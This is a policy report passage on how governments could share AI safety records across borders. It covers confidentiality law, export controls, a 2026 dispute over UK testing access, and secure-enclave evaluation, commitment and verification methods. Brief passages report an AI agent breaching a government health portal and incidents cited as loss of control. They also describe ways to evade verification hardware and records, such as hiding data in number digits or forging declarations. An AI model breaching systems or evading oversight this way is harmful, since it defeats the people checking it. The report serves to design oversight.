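A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training records contain many trade secrets, such as the mixture of data and the settings that kept a run stable. The total compute used reveals less, although competitors could use it to estimate the size of an unreleased model.

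Officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can face personal penalties. A US federal employee can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, so an official who is unsure whether a foreign request is lawful has good reason to refuse it.

The developer can remove the barrier by consenting. A filing form could ask for consent field by field, so that a developer might let every partner government see a model's compute but only one see its data sources. But the developer then controls who sees unfavourable information. A legislature can avoid this by authorising disclosure itself. In 2012 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration share trade secrets from drug-factory inspections with foreign governments that had shown they could protect them. The agency agreed in 2017 to send EU regulators full inspection reports, fourteen years after the two sides first arranged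 to exchange less sensitive information.

### The gateway in Article 78

The EU's AI Act already contains a gateway, a provision permitting disclosures that confidentiality rules would otherwise prevent. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect the information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. But its fifth paragraph lets them exchange "confidential information with regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

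The Commission could use this gateway to send its notifications of models with systemic risk to South Korea's science ministry, but it would first have to sign an arrangement with the ministry. Even then, it could refuse any particular request, because the article permits exchange but does not require it.

The gateway suits testing institutes less well. UK AISI and the US centre evaluate models but don't regulate anyone, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that neither is a regulatory authority. New York's Department of Financial Services clearly is one, so the Commission might be able to send a file to a state regulator but not to the US government's AI testers, unless it read the term more broadly or Washington nominated a federal regulator to receive the file.

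Article 78 also restricts what data authorities can collect and how long they can keep it. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. The Commission therefore couldn't demand a training log for a foreign partner, though it could pass on one it had obtained for its own investigation. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose. An investigator tracing a fault through four years of model versions would want older data kept, so any arrangement should set a retention period for each data field and explain why.

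### Confidentiality in California and New York

California's SB 53 has no provision for sharing reports with foreign governments. The state's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may send reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from whistleblowers, to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. An incident report could therefore reach another country through the federal government, if federal officials were authorized and willing to forward it.

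The provision doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Foreign regulators would probably struggle to obtain these summaries, so they might never learn of an unreleased model.

Anyone abroad can read what developers publish under the act. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised annual report on incidents.

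New York's RAISE Act allows redactions on similar grounds, and it doesn't name foreign governments as recipients of confidential reports either. New York may find it easier to add them because its Department of Financial Services already exchanges confidential information with foreign bank supervisors, though under banking law.

Either state could amend its act, but the US Constitution bars states from making binding agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents. A state would probably have to use a non-binding memorandum, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the memorandum guaranteed enough confidentiality to satisfy Article 78.

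### Testing agreements and classified findings

If a voluntary testing agreement requires confidentiality, a British official who learns that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack may be unable to tell a Canadian colleague. The developer and the testing institute can amend the agreement to specify which bodies may receive results, which fields they may see and whether they may pass the information on. Developers have let two governments test their models together before, when UK AISI and the US centre jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. But a developer can end a voluntary agreement, so an institute that pushes hard for wider sharing risks losing its own access.

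Governments can use and share published findings without asking permission. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors provide for public reports. Even Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, will publish what it discovers about models during training, according to ITPro. But the reports may come too late for a government that needs a finding before a model's release.

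Classification is harder to negotiate because the developer can't lift it. Officials may classify a test result because it describes a usable cyberattack or would help someone design a weapon. Only the government that classified the result can release it, and a recipient usually can't forward it without that government's consent. A record shared by ten governments would therefore need to show which of them could read each classified entry.

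Intelligence agencies often write two versions of a report from the start. The full version stays secret, while a shorter one below a "tear line" leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. For an AI model, the shorter version might state that a named version of the model completed a network attack with its safeguards off, without explaining how. Findings about nuclear weapons are harder to share because US law restricts information about weapon design from the moment someone produces it, and officials can share it with another country only under a special cooperation agreement.

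### Public-records laws

A record can lose its legal protection when it crosses a border. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act, but that exemption does not apply in the UK. If a British department held a copy, anyone could request it under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The department could cite the exemptions for confidential information from other states and for commercial interests, but both would require it to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

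US federal law gives companies somewhat more protection. It exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that an agency can use the exemption without showing that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm.

Before sharing any record, the sender can ask the recipient to identify which exemptions from public disclosure apply, and to consult the sender before answering a public records request. Only the recipient's legislature can offer a firmer guarantee. The legislature should be wary of exempting the whole joint record, because journalists might then be unable to find out that officials had received a serious warning and done nothing.

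### Export controls

Export controls mainly affect model parameters and the technical data needed to build a model. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export, so a British tester who read controlled source code in a San Francisco office could need a licence.

The US government applied such controls to frontier models in 2026. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard, probably about the same episode, says the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A delay of eighteen days could take up most of the time a foreign institute has for testing before release.

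The exporting government can grant a licence or write an exception, and US rules already have an exception for some exports to cooperating governments. Most fields in a joint record shouldn't need either. Nobody can learn how to build a model from a compute total or a test score, and US export rules generally exclude published information. It is less clear whether detailed cyber findings need permission, although the rules exempt some technology that people exchange to report and fix vulnerabilities.

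### Competition law and limits on use

Competition law matters when developers share records with one another. If two developers each knew how much compute the other had reserved for next year, they might compete less hard without agreeing to. Sending those plans to a regulator carries little risk unless the regulator passes them to competitors. This could happen by accident if the joint record let contributors read each other's entries.

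Sharing reports of security flaws carries less antitrust risk. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Authorities can also advise firms on a proposed exchange before it begins, and legislatures can write exemptions. Firms would reduce their legal risk by sharing older or combined figures and leaving out prices and release dates.

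A regulator that compels a company to provide a record can usually use it only for the purpose named in the law. In the three-country example, B's regulator might collect the later-training record to enforce a safety rule, while A's government wants it to check whether the developer moved work abroad to avoid A's law. The developer could challenge the transfer to A in court. B's legislature could prevent the dispute by listing other permitted purposes in the law, or the developer could consent. If logs contain users' messages, data-protection law may separately limit sending them abroad.

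### The 2026 dispute over UK access

An informal White House request caused the most prominent interruption of 2026. In September, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to a group of US organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

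On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

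A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners received them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said this was existing policy for every new frontier model because the developers were American. The security concern was real, since Australian officials had disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June, CNA reported. If a model can find unknown flaws in government systems, each new group with access makes it more likely that someone will exploit those flaws before engineers fix them.

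Keeping the models from British testers would have reduced that risk only a little if hostile states could steal them from the developers. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said the companies' security wouldn't prevent such theft. Irving used to work for the institute that lost access, but he was also in a good position to judge.

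The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was still working closely with Washington and both companies. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. He added that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Astra test is consistent with the policy the US official described only if American testers examined the model first, and public accounts don't establish whether they did.

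News reports differed on whether the White House's action was a request, an order or a ban. The difference matters because a company can apply for a licence under a formal export control or challenge it in court, whereas an informal request offers no such procedure. According to the Greek news site Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, the companies had to choose between withholding their models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure.

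The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Rozen reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The UK therefore appears to have regained its access without gaining any greater right to it.

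A joint record loses more when a test is never run than when its result is kept secret, because governments can declassify a result years later but can't go back and run a missed pre-release evaluation. Other governments couldn't rely on the US centre's unpublished assessments instead. A rule that American testers go first would do less harm if it gave them a fixed number of days and then automatically let partners begin.

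### The UK–Canada partnership

On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will improve how they share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, whose intelligence agencies have worked together for decades.

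These channels already have secure networks, staff with security clearance and rules about who may forward a secret. The two countries could use them to share a classified cyber finding without building a new system. But a developer's confidentiality terms would still apply, and the channels usually connect intelligence and security agencies, so a regulator that needed the finding might never see it. If the finding drew on secret US information, Britain would probably also need American consent before sending it to Canada.

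The partnership's other commitments are looser. The governments will set up regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also plan to work on compatible security standards, which could help each country recognise the other's practices. The announcement doesn't list the records they will exchange or set a deadline. Canada's benefit will depend partly on Britain's access to American models, because UK AISI can't pass on results for a model it hasn't tested.

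### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors: the US, the UK, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, which The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes as a Trump administration initiative to secure the technology supplies needed for AI.

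The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software and "knowledge" whose theft or illicit transfer would give an outsider a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms, where exposing data without authorisation would cause significant harm.

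A model's parameters and training code would fit easily into the first category, and some data-centre logs might fit into the second. An ordinary test score probably belongs in neither. The text targets theft, hostile control and unauthorised transfers, so an exchange under a signed agreement shouldn't conflict with it. But the text doesn't mention evaluation results or give anyone permission to share them. It also doesn't set a common list of controlled technologies or binding joint export controls, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

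The declaration may help later through its five proposed working groups, one of which covers security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. Common rules for storing and forwarding sensitive AI records would be useful, although the text doesn't commit the security group to writing any.

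Its membership could make wider exchange harder. Six of the nine countries in the Network signed, but Canada, France and Kenya did not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics had already faulted the initiative for excluding Canada. If the working groups write rules for signatories alone, the UK could end up with one procedure for Qatar and another for Canada, its partner in the October agreement. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Some EU members worried that the broad wording would restrict their freedom to regulate, but signing wouldn't change the conditions in Article 78.

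China objects to the whole approach. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. The declaration may make Chinese agencies less willing to contribute records, though they already had few arrangements for doing so.

### Would sharing make developers less candid?

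A developer may tell one institute about an embarrassing failure because it trusts the few people who will read the report. If it knows that officials in ten countries will read the report, it may leave out details or not report the failure. Suppose a developer tells one institute about 50 problems a year, then reports only 40 once three more institutes can see them. The four institutes receive 160 reports in total, up from 50, but the ten missing problems may be the most serious, so counting the reports wouldn't show whether sharing had made anyone safer.

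The argument is strongest for voluntary reports. Developers can't easily leave information out of their training logs and chip schedules without making their own work harder. Developers could still resist handing over these records, but regulators with legal powers can demand them and punish false answers.

Developers may also worry more about what readers can do with a report than about who reads it. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to write less about the next incident, even if no foreign government sees the report.

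Written limits on use address the fear that shared information will be used against whoever provides it. In US aviation, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for unintentional violations. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed more than two million reports since 1976. Across borders, more than 120 securities regulators have signed a common memorandum that limits how each can use information received from another, and they continue to exchange it.

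Neither precedent fits AI perfectly. A pilot's report can be anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a description of a frontier model may identify its developer. Securities regulators can often compel firms to answer, so their exchanges are good evidence that regulators will trust written limits, but weaker evidence on whether firms will volunteer more.

A sensible agreement for AI would bar recipients from using a voluntary report as evidence against the developer but let them investigate the same facts with their ordinary powers. A developer then couldn't gain immunity by reporting a problem, and a regulator that learned of a dangerous model could still act. The agreement would also need a penalty for misuse, such as suspending the recipient's access, because developers have little reason to trust a promise that recipients can break without consequence. Governments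 could test whether the limits work by admitting recipients one at a time and comparing how serious and detailed the reports are before and after each one joins.

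## Sharing findings without exposing secrets

A government with permission to share a record may not want to hand over all of it. Often the recipient needs only one fact, such as whether a model's training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Several methods let the holder share such a fact while withholding some or all of the record.

| Method | What others learn | Main cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
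| Public summary | What the publisher chooses to include | Staff time | Routine |
| Restricted tiers | More detail for approved readers | Vetting, secure systems, rules on forwarding | Routine inside governments and between close allies |
| Reading room | What visitors can read and remember | A guarded site and expert visitors | Established for software code |
| Secure processor | The result of an agreed test | Code review, legal work, trust in the chip maker | Small pilots |
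| Commitment | That a record hasn't changed since a certain date | Very little | Mature elsewhere, new to AI reporting |
| Joint computation | A total, or a yes-or-no answer | Little for sums, a great deal for testing a model | Ready for simple sums, impractical for large models |

### Summaries, tiers and reading rooms

Publishing a summary takes the least effort and reaches the most people. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, UK AISI was the only non-American body able to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Within a week, UK AISI publicly warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Governments without access to the model could act on the warning, but they needed the test settings and logs to check it.

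Developers also publish summaries. CyberScoop reported on blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with American and British government researchers. A company writing its own summary can leave out anything it wants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that evaluations reported by developers provide very little confidence on their own.

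Restricted tiers work like the tear line in an intelligence report, but with more than two versions. The public might learn that two institutes had tested a model, while partner regulators would see the model's compute total, scores and test settings. Only a few named specialists would see the prompts and any working attack. Something like this top tier already exists. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work in which its specialists look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

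The more people a tier admits, the more likely a leak becomes. If each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a record in a given year, the risk of a leak that year is about 2 per cent with 20 readers and 18 per cent with 200. The index can also expose secrets. If only models with serious problems have a restricted entry, anyone who can see the index can identify those models. Officials can avoid this by creating a restricted entry for every model they test, even if some entries are empty.

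In a reading room, visitors examine the original material on the owner's terms and take no copy away. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the examples of Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms. Visitors can follow up their own questions, which they can't do with a summary. But they also need to know that the material is genuine. British reviewers of Huawei's code struggled for years to confirm that it matched the software running in telephone networks.

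The other weakness is that visitors remember what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors report only "compliant" or "not compliant" for each judgement. Afterwards, the assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. The researchers also doubt that people would notice much in a huge dataset or model that their software had missed, though people could usefully read shorter documents, such as a developer's plan for running a model.

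### Secure processors

A computer's memory, unlike a visitor's, can be wiped. Secure processors make use of this. They are chips with a protected area, often called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't read. Two organisations that don't trust each other can use one to test a model that only the first holds, using questions that only the second holds.

The developer wants to protect the model's parameters from theft. The evaluator wants to keep the questions out of training data, because a model that has already seen them will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, until recently, one party had to risk exposing its secrets,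 protected by contracts and promises not to log the questions.

With a secure processor, the test would run like this:

1. One party rents a suitable machine from a cloud firm. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special control over it.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. The chip signs the list using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
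3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form. Each also submits its code for the other to approve.
5. The machine runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

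A matching hash in step 3 means little unless the parties know what the software does. Ideally, its source code is public and anyone can rebuild it to get an identical file with the same hash. A single independent expert who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

Step 4 is harder because the code may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide some lines, as long as the machine confirms that those lines use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers could be on the list because it cannot send the evaluator's questions over the internet.

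The parties still have to trust that the cloud firm and the chip manufacturer won't work together to defeat the protection, and they can't inspect some of the chip's lowest-level software. Most of the suitable chips come from American companies, so China might not accept them for checking an agreement with the United States. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model and the questions.

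### Trials of secure processors

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software called PySyft for this kind of work, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Instead of secret material, the participants used GPT-2, an old public language model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

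The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the participants spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had a real secret at stake, and the researcher running the test could see the model's design.

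Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on Amazon's secure machines, which had no graphics processors (the chips that normally run large models). They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The slower chips therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the protection roughly doubled that. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

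The prototype's most useful feature for a joint record is its signed statement, which links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. Unlike a hash on a form, the statement is good evidence that the testers used the files it identifies. The Cambridge design publishes these statements in a public log. If a developer also ran its released model on secure processors, users could check that it was the version the testers examined.

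In March 2026 the US centre, then still called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations would use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential, and the research would inform voluntary standards. The announcement named no model or dataset and reported no results. Because the centre later had to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders may not know whether any tests followed.

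The first trials with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026 and used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

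Trask and colleagues acknowledge important limits to the trials in their 2026 paper. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace in time, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of that code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the machine's software. Because Google owned both the cloud and the model, the evaluators depended on Google for much of the proof that it couldn't see their questions. The paper gives no scores, so it provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

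The test machine also had only one H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Participants in the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about a model. Speed may be less of a problem, since Nvidia says the slowdown on an H100 is under 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

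Companies already sell or operate similar systems for private AI services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites Microsoft's as a sign that the technology is becoming practical. But such systems need a lot of checking. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed its privacy protections. A review of Google's Private AI Compute by the security firm NCC Group (2025) took ten consultants a total of 100 working days, even though it left out the underlying secure-processor platform. Governments would probably want at least as thorough a review before putting a frontier model or a classified test into a shared machine.

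### Committing to a record before revealing it

A commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a record now and show them later. For run A1 in the earlier example, the developer would do the following:

1. It writes the record when the run ends: 20,000 chips, 90 days, 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. It adds a long random number and calculates the hash of the record and the number together.
3. It deposits only the hash with a registry, which dates it and sends copies to other governments.
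4. A year later, an investigator asks for the record. The developer hands over the record and the random number.
5. The investigator calculates the hash again and compares it with the deposit.

If the developer had changed a single digit, the two hashes would differ. Without the random number, anyone who knew the rest of the record could work out the compute total by hashing every possible value and seeing which one matched, because a total with two significant figures has only 270 possible values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

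A match proves that nobody has rewritten the record since the deposit, but not that the record was true. If the developer had written 6.2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the real figure, the hashes would still match. The hashes also can't show whether the developer left out other runs. And if the registry accepted more than one deposit for the same run, the developer could deposit a true record and a false one, then reveal whichever was more convenient.

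Commitments still make lying harder. A developer that wants to lie has to choose its false figure before it knows what investigators will ask or what the cloud provider's logs will show. If it later gives a different figure to another government, the two governments can check which figure matches the commitment.

They can also reduce how much a developer has to reveal. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure in which a developer commits to many pieces of data and an inspector chooses a few to open. Suppose a training log has 1,000 pages, each with its own hash, and 50 pages are false. An inspector who opens 60 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false page, while 94 per cent of the log stays secret. The inspector would still need to compare the page with other evidence, such as electricity records, to recognise that it was false.

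### Adding up numbers without showing them

Joint computation, also called secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute an answer from their combined data without any party revealing its own. Suppose states A, B and C have 400,000, 250,000 and 100,000 AI chips, respectively. They want to know the total, but each wants to keep its own number secret.

The states agree to work modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Each state splits its number into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its number modulo 1,000. A's shares, for example, are 617, 908 and 875, which add up to 2,400, or 400 modulo 1,000. Each state then keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

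| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (400) | 617 | 908 | 875 |
| From B (250) | 333 | 512 | 405 |
| From C (100) | 720 | 144 | 236 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | 670 | 564 | 516 |

Each state adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,750, which modulo 1,000 is 750, the true total. B has seen only one of A's shares, 908, which is compatible with A's number being anything from 0 to 999. The states need to choose a modulus larger than any possible total, because a total of 1,200 would appear here as 200.

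This procedure doesn't stop a state from entering a false number. If C splits 50 into shares instead of 100, the total comes out as 700 and the arithmetic still works. Only C can then calculate the true total, by adding the missing 50. The secrecy also helps C, because no other state can compare C's entry with satellite images or sales records. The states could each commit to their numbers beforehand so that inspectors could check one later, but checking it would still require someone to count the chips.

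The method also fails with only two states. If A and B learn that they have 650 thousand chips between them, A can subtract its own 400 thousand and know that B has 250 thousand. No encryption can prevent this, because A needs only the total and its own number. With three states, B and C could work out A's number by sharing theirs with each other. If a fourth state joined and the total rose from 750 thousand to 900 thousand while the others' numbers stayed the same, they would know that the newcomer had 150 thousand.

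Two parties can protect themselves better by asking a yes-or-no question. In the earlier example, country A's regulator has a record of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model and country B's has one of 5 × 10²⁵. They could ask whether the sum is above 10²⁶. The answer would be yes, and A would learn only that B's figure was above 3.8 × 10²⁵. Trask and colleagues explain how a secure processor could make such a comparison, using the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The parties would have to limit the number of questions, because ten well-chosen ones can identify any whole number from 0 to 1,023.

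Governments could do a simple sum like this on ordinary computers, but more ambitious uses are difficult. OpenMined describes the components of such privacy technologies as mature but says they have been hard to combine into practical systems. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without showing the data behind it, would in theory suit many checks on AI. Harack and colleagues consider these proofs impractical at scale for now because they need an enormous amount of computation, and aren't sure the proofs could be used to answer most of the questions governments would ask.

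### The Oxford proposal for a shared data centre

The Oxford report combines several of these methods to check compliance with an international agreement. Suppose A has to show B that it trained a model within agreed limits. A trains the model in its own data centre, where the equipment produces commitments to the data, code and parameters as A uses them. B receives only the commitments. Later, A sends the actual data, encrypted, to a second data centre in a neutral country. That centre first checks that the data matches the commitments, then runs B's tests on it using secure processors. The two governments learn only whether A complied.

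Both governments would inspect the neutral data centre's hardware and monitor it continuously, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory in an emergency. B could keep the content of its tests secret so that A couldn't prepare for them, but A would need assurance that the tests weren't a way of stealing its data. The code for running the tests would therefore be open to both.

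A's data centre could produce the commitments using either the secure processors already built into some leading AI chips or new, narrow-purpose verification hardware on the network. The network devices would save a full copy of the traffic for A and send B a stream of hashes. Saving every message between thousands of chips would be impractical, so the devices would probably cover only the traffic entering and leaving large groups of chips. A could use both methods, which would make cheating harder.

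Harack and colleagues prefer separate network devices to new features inside AI chips, mainly because governments could inspect the devices. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can examine them all without destroying the chip. The network devices could use older, simpler chips, which the two governments might manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop compute meters inside AI chips, and another four years for enough of those chips to come into use.

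More elaborate add-on hardware could confirm other parts of a training record, such as the amount of compute and data, the number of parameters, and which evaluations the developer ran at each point in training (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). But Ansari warns that the mechanisms most useful for checking treaties are the least mature.

The Oxford report is optimistic that governments could check compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it names substantial obstacles. The biggest technical obstacle for the neutral data centre is security. Few if any organisations can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and the centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets of at least two of those states. Letting both sides inspect it would make it harder to protect, and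 someone with physical access might be able to break into the secure processors. Disconnecting the site from outside networks would help, but it would also make it hard for the two governments to monitor the site remotely.

Nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install the network devices on a large scale, or whether hardware simple enough for both sides to trust would be fast enough. A could also try to smuggle information past the devices, for example by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary numbers or using a tiny transmitter. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, B would need tests good enough to recognise a breach of the agreement, and according to the report, such tests are far from ready for decisions this important.

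The governments would also have to agree on a location. The host country could seize the building, and either party could leave the agreement. The system also can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because data could enter or leave through them. Many AI agents now depend on such tools, so the governments might be able to check how a developer trained an agent but not everything the agent did once it was online.

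## Auditing what developers declare

A hash can't show whether a training record was true when the developer deposited it. To find out, an auditor has to compare the record with other evidence, such as the saved checkpoints, the training data and the finished model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declared work, which a developer may misdescribe, from undeclared work. In the earlier example, the developer declared that run A1 used 20,000 chips for 90 days and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer misdescribed that run if a tenth of the training data was code for breaking into computer networks and it recorded the code as general text. If it also trained a second model on another 20,000 chips and told nobody, that work was undeclared. An auditor could check every line of A1's record without learning that the second model existed.

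For declared work, the auditor has to confirm that the developer made the model as described and that the model has the claimed properties, such as a test score. To check for undeclared work, inspectors have to account for what known data centres were doing and search for hidden ones.

### Six layers of verification

The same paper proposes six layers of verification for states that want to check each other's large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

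| Layer | What it contributes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work, which gives the most detailed view | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
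| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work done, while trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Forged records might pass |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers point to false records | Some people lie well |
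| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without the other side's help | Other countries can't easily confirm it |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three need no new technology, so governments could start using them sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

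Each layer, fully built, should be able to verify compliance alone, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the system. Suppose three layers each miss a false declaration 30 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), but if they share a weakness, the figure could be as high as 30 per cent. The taps and the sensors may well share a weakness, since the data from both would probably be analysed on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured. Someone who broke into that cluster could defeat both layers.

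The working paper, from the US research organisation RAND, had not gone through formal peer review. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices it describes.

### Checking a training record

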